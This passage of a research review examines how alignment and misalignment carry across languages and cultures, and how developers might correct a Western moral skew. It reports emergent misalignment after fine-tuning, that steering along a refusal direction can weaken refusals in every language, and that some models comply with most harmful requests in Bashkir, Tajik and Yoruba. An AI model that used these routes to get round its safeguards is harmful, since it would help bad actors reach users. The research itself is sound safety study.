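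The researchers would then need models that had learned from different cultures. OLMo 3 and Apertus are available, but they differ in much more than language. It would be better to pretrain two small models on the same amount of text, one mostly English and the other mostly Chinese, and give both the same post-training. Here are some invented results, as percentages of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Mostly English model | Mostly Chinese model |
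|---|---|---|
| Neutral (15) | 2 | 3 |
| Unlucky in China and Japan (4) | 2 | 6 |
| Unlucky in English-speaking countries (13) | 5 | 3 |

The raw percentages matter less than how each unlucky number compares with the neutral one. For the number 4, the quantity of interest is

D = (6 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 3 points,

the extra damage in the Chinese model minus the extra damage in the English one. For 13 it is (3 − 3) − (5 − 2) = −3 points. Opposite signs like these would be strong evidence that a model's culture determines which taboos can make it misaligned. If both values were close to zero, the models would be reacting to something other than local superstition, or to nothing at all.

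Detecting such small differences requires many answers. If each model answers eight questions 200 times, giving 1,600 answers, a rate of 3% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. D combines four such rates, so its standard error would be about 0.9 points, small enough to detect a difference of 3 points but not 1. The researchers should also repeat the fine-tuning with several different random starting points, since these can change the outcome. Domingues and colleagues lacked the resources to do this. The test questions should be asked in both languages, because misbehaviour learned in one may not carry over fully to the other.

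The language mix might make no difference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models pretrained on different text about AI. The models differed in how well they behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The study didn't vary whose customs the models had read about, and the advice it used is harmful in any culture. Its results suggest that the two models in the proposed experiment would be about equally vulnerable to bad medical advice, and the researchers could test this before comparing taboos.

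Varying the assistant's reason for choosing room 4 could help identify the cause. In one version of the data, the assistant would give an innocent reason, such as the room's view of the garden. In another, it would sneer at people who worry about the number. If the model infers a character, the innocent reason should remove most of the effect and the sneer should increase it, even in the English model. If a general sense of "bad" is responsible, the room 4 data should make the Chinese model somewhat misaligned whatever reason the assistant gives.

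Unlucky numbers are a mild taboo, so a null result would not rule out an effect of more serious ones. The same method would work for food taboos. An assistant could recommend fish curry to a Brahmin widow in one dataset and to a married Brahmin woman in the other, with the same recipe in both.

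## Whether good and bad behaviour carry over from English to other languages

A model that misbehaves after fine-tuning on English text may or may not misbehave when someone writes to it in Hindi. The same goes for good behaviour that developers teach in English. Studies often don't separate whether behaviour carries over between languages from whether it carries over between cultures.

Suppose a developer trains a model in English to refuse to help anyone poison a neighbour. If the model also refuses in Odia, the main language of Bhubaneswar, the training has carried over to another language. But people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar agree about poisoning, so the test doesn't measure transfer between cultures. That requires an act that people in the two cities judge differently, such as serving fish to a widow. The test could be entirely in English, since many Indians write in English.

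Nearly all the relevant experiments use English prompts and translations of them, so they test only transfer between languages.

### Misalignment learned in English

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the most direct test. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on English datasets of "insecure text" and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, though unevenly. The languages seemed to share one direction for misalignment inside the model, and the effect was strongest in the languages whose activations overlapped most with that direction.

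Bad behaviour can carry over from English to languages as distant as Yoruba. The link with overlap is harder to interpret, because weak command of a language could look like resistance to misalignment. A model that writes poor Hausa might show little overlap with the shared direction and also give few answers coherent enough to count as malicious.

According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), Kim and Kang (2026) found that evil vectors transferred better from high-resource languages, which have plenty of text online, to low-resource ones than the other way round. An English vector should therefore affect a model's Yoruba more than a Yoruba vector affects its English. This may be because a model writes less convincing villains in Yoruba, which would make the Yoruba vector noisier.

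Zhang and colleagues found that cultural knowledge from languages with little text moves mostly the other way, into English. The two studies used very different methods, but together they suggest that a model could learn a small culture's customs from that culture's language and still take its idea of evil largely from English.

### A shared direction for refusal

Models with safety training also have a direction for refusing requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for it in 14 languages. They used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English requests into the other 13, then contrasted the two kinds of request to find a direction for each language.

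They then added the English direction to the activations while models answered harmful requests in other languages. In most languages, Google's Gemma 2 9B no longer complied with any of the requests, but in Yoruba compliance only fell from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one. The researchers could also use a direction from a single language to weaken refusals in every language. They describe the directions from different languages as approximately parallel.

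Parallel directions don't make a model equally safe in every language, however. Imagine a model that refuses any request lying beyond 5 along its refusal direction, with these average positions:

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 4 |

In both English and Yoruba, harmful requests lie farther along the same line than harmless ones, so the directions from harmless to harmful are parallel. But the typical harmful request in Yoruba is at 4, below the threshold of 5 for refusal, so the model answers it. Adding 2 to the Yoruba positions would move harmful requests to 6 and harmless ones to 4, and the model would refuse only the harmful ones.

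Wang and colleagues think that real models have this problem. They measured how well the two kinds of request separate with the silhouette score. For a request at an average distance a from requests of its own kind and b from those of the other kind, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and a higher average means a cleaner separation. English had the highest score in all three models they examined this way. Yet the scores don't explain Yoruba very well. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation was better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though they lie close to the harmless ones.

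The method may also have made the directions look more alike than they are. Before computing the direction for each language, the researchers discarded harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. This left requests that the model already handled in that language much as it would in English.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little online text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one Qwen model in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik.

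| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | – |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction helped in all three languages, but far less in Bashkir and Tajik, where it was most needed. The Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one and had similar effects in other languages. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (a cosine of −0.01). The two were more alike at later layers, so the model may do something similar in Bashkir at a different step of its calculation.

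Ivanova's figures support the conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect on refusals of requests in those two languages. Ivanova extends this conclusion to all languages, but by the study's own measure, the Tajik direction had about 63% of the largest possible effect on Belarusian requests and 30% on English ones. The Tajik direction evidently contains part of what the English direction contains.

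The translations are a weak point. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without knowing the three languages themselves, and was least confident about the Bashkir. A model could answer a garbled request because it failed to detect the harm. Ivanova also warns that people from another culture may not consider a translated request equally harmful. Yoo and colleagues cite a study by Oppong and colleagues in which the English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages, so the problem is probably not limited to these translations.

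### The assistant in thirty-one languages

Yoo and colleagues looked beyond refusal for a direction that represents the assistant's whole character in Qwen3-32B. They had the model answer 50 questions as itself, then again in 30 roles, such as angel, shaman, hacker and prisoner. They derived the direction from the contrast between the assistant and the roles, and repeated this in 31 languages.

The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, which correspond to angles of about 68 and 24 degrees. It tended to rise with the language's share of web pages in Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.774. Yoo and colleagues also tried the persona-vector method, which contrasted the assistant with only five roles. The table gives average cosines with English for both methods:

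| Share of web pages | Languages | Assistant against 30 roles | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The persona vectors are noticeably closer to each other, so the exact cosines depend on the method, but both methods give the same order.

Random variation explains little of this. Two separate runs in English had a cosine of 0.97 with each other, and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.89. Similarity to English vocabulary did not explain the pattern either, after controlling for web share. Tokenization explains part of it. Text in rare languages takes up more tokens, and languages with more tokens per character had lower cosines, even after controlling for web share.

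The directions also seem to mean much the same thing in most languages. The English word that best matched the direction was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

Chinese is an exception, with one of the largest shares of the web but a cosine with English of only 0.62. Its cosine with the other non-English languages averaged 0.51, while theirs with each other averaged 0.79. The assistant and the roles were also farther apart in Chinese than in any other language. Qwen3's developer is Chinese, so the model presumably learned from much more Chinese text than the web share suggests. Yoo and colleagues speculate that the assistant has an additional trait in Chinese, perhaps connected with the model's evasive answers on politically sensitive topics, but they could not test this without the training data. If they are right, training a model to follow local rules in one language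 can produce a different version of the assistant in that language, even when the language has plenty of text.

The translated questions provide little evidence of how cultures differ in what people want from an assistant. They are about dropping out of college, a mistake on a medical bill and what to focus on in one's twenties. A question written by a Swahili speaker might elicit a different character from the Swahili assistant, or it might make that assistant more like the English one because the model would understand the question better. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations, and no native speakers checked them.

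### How both findings can hold

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Yoo and colleagues also tested 11 of the 13 non-English languages in the study by Wang and colleagues, and none of the 11 was in the group with the least text. For languages like these, Yoo and colleagues found fairly high cosines too. Agreement with English was usually weaker in the languages with very little text that both studies covered or that Ivanova added.

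The studies also measured different things. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in much the same way in any language, and the model only has to choose whether to help or refuse. A model's character includes its tone, its politeness, and how readily it drops its usual manner when asked to play a shaman, so it can vary more between languages.

Directions also don't need to be parallel for steering to work. If a researcher pushes the activations a distance c along the English direction, and that direction forms an angle θ with the one for another language, then

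movement along the other language's direction = c · cos θ.

At the average cosine of 0.743, a push of 10 units along the English direction moves the activations 7.4 units along the other language's own direction and 6.7 units at right angles to it. For Swahili, the figures are 3.8 and 9.3. A strong enough push can therefore change behaviour even in Swahili, though most of it is at right angles to the Swahili direction and may have other effects.

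Yoo and colleagues tested steering with harmful requests that also tried to draw the model out of its role as an assistant. Across nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant role cut the average share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one made little difference. The gap was about 2 percentage points when they steered away from the assistant role. When they steered towards it, only the weakest steering produced a clear gap, of similar size. This suggests that steering works mostly through the part of the direction shared with English, although an average over nine languages could hide a larger gap in Swahili.

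Safeguards that depend on exact positions transfer less well. One proposed safeguard raises a model's activations whenever they fall below a certain point on the assistant direction. When Yoo and colleagues set that point using English, the model's ordinary English answers lay above it, but its ordinary answers in all 30 other languages lay below it, so the safeguard would interfere with normal conversations in those languages.

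Some of the measurements were repeated on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Similarity to English again rose with a language's share of the web. The correlation was 0.83 for Gemma and 0.48 for Llama, so the strength of the pattern varies between models.

### Harmless training with uneven effects

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples have nothing to do with safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,000 harmless questions and answers in nine languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Irish and Tagalog. They repeatedly fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, producing a set of 357 models including the originals. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been fine-tuned in another language, the same requests in that language.

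The effects differed greatly between models. In every language except Irish, Gemma 3 1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests after training. The smallest Qwen model mostly complied with fewer, possibly because training had damaged its general abilities. Changes in refusals did not consistently match changes in scores on a knowledge test, so a developer could not detect the problem by checking that the model still answered ordinary questions well.

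Training Gemma 3 4B in a language other than English generally made it refuse slightly more often in English but much less often in the training language. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance rate had started low, which makes a fourfold rise easier. But if a single shared direction had controlled its refusals, one would expect the same training to push them the same way in both languages.

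The experiment shows that training in another language can affect refusals in English. It doesn't show how English training affects other languages, because the researchers tested the English-trained models only in English. Their fine-tuning was also fairly aggressive, though refusals still changed with a gentler setting.

### An English instruction in sixteen languages

Developers can also give a model written instructions on how to behave, often in English even when the users speak another language. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) argues that such instructions can do harm in some languages, an effect it calls "alignment backfire". "Iatrogenesis" is the medical term for harm that treatment causes.

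Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, placed groups of ten AI agents in a fictional residence under an authority figure who became increasingly coercive. Some or all of the agents received an English instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Programs then counted keywords and other markers in the conversations to calculate

pathology = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech),

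where z is the number of standard deviations above average. Private thoughts were passages that agents wrote in brackets or between asterisks.

In English, the index fell from +1.27 when none of the ten agents had the instruction to −1.22 when all of them did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to +1.00. Fukui then tested 16 languages. The index fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, including Dutch, Italian, French and Japanese.

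The word "backfire" overstates the results. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell in a first round, then tested the two groups again with intermediate numbers of instructed agents. Across both rounds, the average increase in the "backfire" group was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups came entirely from private thoughts, which agents wrote in brackets, and writing more of them does not necessarily mean an agent behaved worse. The instruction had similar effects on sexual content and protective speech in both groups. When the scenario turned to forced intimacy, fully instructed groups refused 74% of the time in Japanese and only 37% in English.

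No native speakers checked the 16 translations. The instruction lowered the index in English in all three models, but the Japanese reversal appeared only in the Llama model, not in those from OpenAI and Alibaba. The study also tested only an instruction in the prompt, so it can't show how far moral training carries over to other languages.

About 89% of the protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change to the rules. The Japanese figure was the same with and without the instruction. If the keywords captured this correctly, the model had learned from its training text a Japanese way of protecting people, and the English instruction did not replace it. But the increases in the index did not follow a simple divide between individualist and collectivist societies, since the largest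 were in Dutch, Italian and French.

### What English moral training takes with it

Good behaviour may generalise from narrow training, as misalignment does. Rao and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with a few dozen examples of good advice, though these may only have restored behaviour the model had already learned. Researchers could try the same repair on the misaligned Tiny Aya, using good answers in English, and then test the model in Yoruba. If the misalignment had spread to Yoruba but the repair did not, a developer who checked only English answers would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

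If a model used the same direction for good conduct in every language, examples that taught it not to cheat people in English would make it more honest in Swahili too. English moral training would also carry over local views, such as an American view of whether a new wife should give up her career for her husband. If languages shared only part of the direction, both the honesty and the view of marriage would carry over more weakly, and in some cases the model would have learned neither.

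The results suggest that good and bad behaviour partly carry over from English to other languages. Languages with plenty of text overlap enough that most of the moral content of English training probably reaches French or Spanish speakers. The overlap seems weaker in Swahili, Bashkir and Tajik. The Chinese results show that the amount of text is not the only factor, and Gemma's refusals after training in Portuguese show that the same training can have opposite effects in two languages.

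Where English training is weak, a more local morality does not necessarily replace it. Ivanova's model answered harmful requests in Bashkir, although people in Bashkortostan presumably condemn most of the acts involved too. Speakers of such languages may get less protection from harm without getting answers that better fit their values.

Two studies provide some indirect evidence that parochial values cross between languages. Vicario and colleagues got apparently Western answers in every language, and Jeripity Venkata found that family advice depended more on nationality than on language. But the models could have learned these values from English text in pretraining, or separately from text in each language, so the studies don't show that values taught in English post-training spread.

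A more direct test would teach a model two lessons in English, one that nearly everyone accepts and one that is parochial. The first might be never to help a shopkeeper cheat customers, and the second always to put a young person's own choice of spouse before the parents' wishes. Hindi speakers would write new dilemmas on both subjects, and researchers would measure the model's answers before and after training. For each lesson,

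carry-over = (change in Hindi) / (change in English).

Suppose the lesson about cheating changed 20% of the answers in English and 15% in Hindi, a carry-over of 0.75. If the carry-over for the lesson about marriage were similar, parochial values would be transferring as readily as shared ones. If it were much lower, that would suggest that what the model had learned about marriage from Hindi text counteracted the English lesson. The researchers would need to start with a model whose answers on both subjects could still improve, because one that already refused to help any shopkeeper cheat could not show a change in either language.

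## Whether the Western skew should be corrected, and how

If moral lessons taught to a model in English also affect its answers to people who write in other languages, developers have to decide which lessons to teach. Better measurements cannot settle this, because someone can accept that a model's answers are closer to American opinion than Nigerian opinion and still think the American answers are right.

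### A clock and a daughter

Pluralists hold that a model used worldwide should not impose one region's taboos. They reason that no region has special authority over what is forbidden, and that a model that gives everyone the same moral advice puts pressure on people whose customs differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a "Silicon Valley default" with pluralistic alignment, which means building models that serve people with different values.

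Universalists reply that some rights belong to everyone, regardless of local custom, and that a model should not help anyone violate them. They can appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. In 1947, American anthropologists had warned the UN commission drafting that declaration against universal values.

A third position distinguishes respecting a taboo from endorsing it. Its premise is that people can take account of a rule without believing in it. For example, a polite visitor to Bhubaneswar doesn't serve fish to a widow, even if the visitor sees nothing wrong with it.

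Suppose a user in London wants help choosing a clock as a retirement present for a colleague in Shanghai. In Mandarin, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending a dying relative. All three sides can agree that the model should mention this, since the warning respects the colleague's customs and violates nobody's rights. They might disagree if the user asked whether a clock really brings bad luck. A pluralist who wanted the model to adopt local beliefs would have it say yes. Under the third position, the model should say no but still suggest a different gift, such as a pen.

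A father might ask a model how to punish his daughter for marrying a man her parents rejected. Pluralism offers no clear answer, because the father and daughter come from the same culture and disagree. If the model adopts the view of most of their neighbours, it imposes that view on the daughter, much as an American default would impose a foreign view on the father.

Universalism does better here, but it gives only a partial answer. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration requires the free consent of both spouses, so the model should not help the father beat his daughter, lock her up or force her to divorce. The article doesn't cover whether he may stay away from the wedding or stop paying her rent. The advice that Jeripity Venkata collected often put the individual's choice first, which goes further than human rights require.

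The third position, respecting taboos without endorsing them, also has a problem. The model can acknowledge the father's shame and explain what his relatives may expect of him without agreeing that the daughter deserves punishment. But observing the clock taboo only requires the user to choose a different present, while following the father's rule would harm his daughter. The position therefore still needs an account of rights or harm to determine when respect should stop.

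The widow's fish falls between these cases. A model can easily give a widow recipes without fish if she asks. If her son asks how to stop her eating it, the model has to weigh her freedom against what he sincerely believes is an injury to his father's spirit. A reasonable rule would be to help people observe their own taboos but be much more reluctant to help them impose taboos on others. This rule gives individual freedom a lot of weight, so it is not culturally neutral either.

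### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains elements of all three positions. The October 2025 edition calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission, a universalist starting point. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is more pluralist. It explains that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society.

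On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI also added a default on social norms. Another value, minimising harm, includes respecting firm safety boundaries.

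These rules settle the case of the clock. They also rule out helping the father with violence, but the word "relevant" leaves open whether his relatives' norms count when he asks about milder punishments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

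OpenAI also recruited about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries to review model behaviour on subjects where values differ, and it changed the Spec in response to some but not all of the disagreements. The participants could explain their judgments in their own languages, but they all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Like the people in Zewail and colleagues' online survey, they may have held more Western views than their compatriots.

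### Less Western answers and human rights

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether models that give less Western answers are also more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. It put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages. All five models are now old, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM date from 2022.

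For each model, the researchers ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. They used rank correlation to compare this ranking with five others, one for each trait in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

To measure conflict with human rights, they gave each answer to three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, along with the articles of a human rights charter. They counted a violation if at least two models classified the answer as violating an article. They used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and charters from South-East Asia (ASEAN), the Arab countries and Africa. The table shows the rank correlation for "Western" and the share of answers that violated each charter.

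| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most Western of the five models, yet its violation rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's. Under all three regional charters, GPT-3.5 had more violations than BLOOM, the least Western model. The paper lists 279 survey items, so a difference of one percentage point is about three answers. BLOOM's original version also wasn't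 post-trained as an assistant, which could explain some of its worse answers.

The measure has problems too. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged their own answers as well as the other models'. In a check on 150 answers, the assessors agreed with the researchers' final verdict 91% of the time. But if about 14% of answers were violations, a judge that never found any would have been right about 86% of the time. Most of the assessors' mistakes were on answers that the two human annotators had disagreed about, such as not wanting drug addicts as neighbours. One supposed violation, GPT-4 and BLOOM's answer that officials "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, was a statement of fact.

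Some individual answers support the universalists better than the totals do. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. A developer who corrected the skew by matching national surveys would have to make the model less firm against wife-beating for Tajik users. But despite their Western skew, GPT-3.5 and BLOOM both agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

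### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model whose views to represent, which requires no training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a study by Tao and colleagues in which naming a nationality brought later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71–81% of countries. It did not help for the other 19–29%, and someone has to specify the culture each time. Haslett and colleagues found only small gains from giving Chinese and American models a matching persona.

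Giving a model a persona can also fail completely. Czolgowski and Iyasele described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked three models how important God is to each kind of person, from 1 to 10. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 7 for almost everyone. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B mostly answered 7 or 8 even for Chinese people, although 52% of Chinese participants in the World Values Survey had answered 1.

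Changing the language of the prompt may only change the direction of the skew. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in Chinese about everyday subjects such as food and festivals. Judges found an East Asian leaning in 38–48% of the answers and a Western leaning in 8–14%.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Czolgowski and Iyasele also tried to correct two of their models by fine-tuning. They measured error by how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's spread of answers into the human one:

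distance = (1/9) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to 9,

where F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower and G(k) is the same share for the model. In the earlier example of a country split evenly between 1 and 10, a model that always answers 5 is at a distance of 0.5, although it nearly matches the average.

For each model, researchers picked the five groups of people it represented worst. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, all five were American. They fine-tuned it on 1,180 examples, each pairing a non-religious question from the World Values Survey with the most common answer in one of the five groups. When they asked Bielik about God again, its error fell for all five groups, by 17% on average. Qwen's five groups were all Chinese, and the same method increased its error for four of them, with an average increase of 14%.

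Despite Bielik's improvement, its error rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, by 50% on average, while falling for 20 of the 23 Slovak ones. The five groups it now represented worst were all Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over. The fine-tuning had apparently pushed its answers upwards for everyone, which made them more accurate for religious Americans and Slovaks but less accurate for secular Chinese people.

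The researchers say that Bielik learned cultural patterns from other questions and applied them to religion. Their own results give reason to doubt this. Of the 12 American groups not used in training, six improved and six got worse, whereas a model that had learned how Americans answer should have improved for most of them. Averaged over all 63 groups, the error rose slightly. But the three countries ended up closer together, because Bielik had started with its smallest error on China:

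| | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Whether this is an improvement depends on which matters more, the average error or equal treatment. The study also tested only one question. The researchers avoided homosexuality and abortion because models might refuse to answer, so the results may not apply to the subjects where the Western skew is clearest.

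A developer could correct the skew separately for each group of users. *CuMA* (2026) proposes a mixture of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and uses demographic information to choose between them. An adapter for Americans need not then affect answers for Chinese users. But the system would need to know the user's demographics, and it could still treat a Chinese Christian as a typical secular Chinese person.

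Examples of local harms may be better training data than survey averages. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful requests and labelled about a third of them as local, meaning that a reader needs to know the culture to see the harm. In one Filipino example, the user asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group left out of the education system, should not be educated. Training a small model only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global requests by about 78%, more than training only on global harms did. This suggests that local knowledge and universal standards can support each other, although prejudice against the Badjao is a real harm, not a harmless taboo. The fine-tuning on trap questions by He and colleagues, which at first made the model too cautious, is closer to the taboo problem.

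### A debate between five personas

Tan and colleagues tried to correct a model's answers without training it. Five copies of the model play different people: a Dutch urban planner, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a public health worker in Nairobi, a Jordanian caterer and an engineer in Chennai. Each copy answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own to bring out what all five answers have in common. Another copy then combines the revised answers into one.

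They tested this on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese. In English, a panel of model judges found no cultural leaning in 69% of GPT-4o's direct answers and 86% of its answers after debate. In Chinese, the figure rose from 77% to 83%. The personas seem to matter, since removing them lowered the English score from 80% to 59% in a separate test with a single judge. Adding a third round of debate lowered it from 80% to 64%, perhaps because too much revision removes useful detail.

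These scores depend heavily on the judge. One Chinese model rated 99% of GPT-4o's direct answers in English as having no leaning, while a Llama model rated only 10% of the same answers that way. The judges on the panel also played people from different cultures, so they may have favoured answers from a debate between similar characters. The method is also expensive, because each answer takes 11 calls to the model instead of one.

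Looking for common ground could also remove the information a user needs. Only the student from Guangzhou would be likely to know about the clock, and the final answer might leave that out and say that a thoughtful present is welcome everywhere. In the daughter's case, a compromise between individual rights and family honour could be worse than a firm refusal to help punish her. Tan and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas or claim that neutrality is always best.

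### Making languages more alike

Developers also try to make a model handle different languages in the same way, so that it can use in Greek or Korean what it learned in English. This could spread safety training to languages with little text, but it could also spread the skew. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B, using six languages. They scored each method by

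transfer = change in accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere,

localisation = change in accuracy on questions whose answer depends on the culture.

Questions of the second kind named no country, like Mor-Lan and colleagues' question about the emergency number. All four methods tested improved transfer but reduced localisation. Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised accuracy on the universal questions by 1.9 percentage points but lowered it on the local ones by 3.4. Training on translated conversations reduced localisation the least, but it improved transfer by only 0.9 points.

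Steering recovered some of what the model had lost. The researchers used Veselovsky and colleagues' method to find a direction for local answers, then added a direction towards English at layer 20 of the model's 48 layers and the local direction at layer 28. This gave better results on both kinds of question than steering towards English alone, and it made the model less likely to give British or American answers in other languages. The trade-off remained, and models with the strongest cross-language training responded less to steering.

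Han and colleagues count a Chinese answer to a Chinese question as a success, while Tan and colleagues would count many such answers as biased. A developer therefore has to decide what a good answer is before choosing a correction, since the same correction can raise the score on one benchmark and lower it on the other. Language is also only a rough guide to culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jinnai in which English training data with Japanese moral norms worked better for Japan than Japanese data with Western norms.

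### Answers and the idea behind them

A model can give a corrected answer without having a corrected idea of evil. Prompts and debates leave a model's weights unchanged, so they can only affect how it uses what it has already learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it could have shifted Bielik's answers about God just by making the model more likely to choose high numbers.

The study by Han and colleagues gives the best evidence on this question, though it concerns everyday facts rather than morality. Since steering restored some local answers, training must have suppressed part of the model's local knowledge without erasing it. The researchers believe some of the rest was lost for good, but their steering may have been too crude to bring it back.

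The evidence about evil itself is less direct. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiment, ordinary post-training seems to have left much of the representation from pretraining in place. A few hundred examples about taboos would probably change it even less. But their evil vector represented malice, and they weren't trying to correct a cultural skew.

Researchers could use the pairs of passages about the swing, the widow's fish and the sewer to test directly whether fine-tuning changes a model's idea of evil or only its output. They would extract an evil vector and measure the pairs against it, fine-tune the model on judgments by people in Bhubaneswar, then extract a new vector and measure the pairs again. If the model now condemned the widow's meal but the meal still scored no higher for evil than the sewer, only the output would have changed. If the meal's score moved towards that of the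 push off the swing and the sewer's stayed the same, the idea itself would have changed.

Such training could also have side effects. In English text, a man who insists on always knowing where his wife is is often a jealous or violent husband. If a developer trained a model to agree with such a man because most people in some country do, the model might also act like a jealous or violent husband in other conversations. Czolgowski and Iyasele could not have noticed this, since they tested their models only on the importance of God. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on survey answers should therefore run the usual tests for emergent misalignment.
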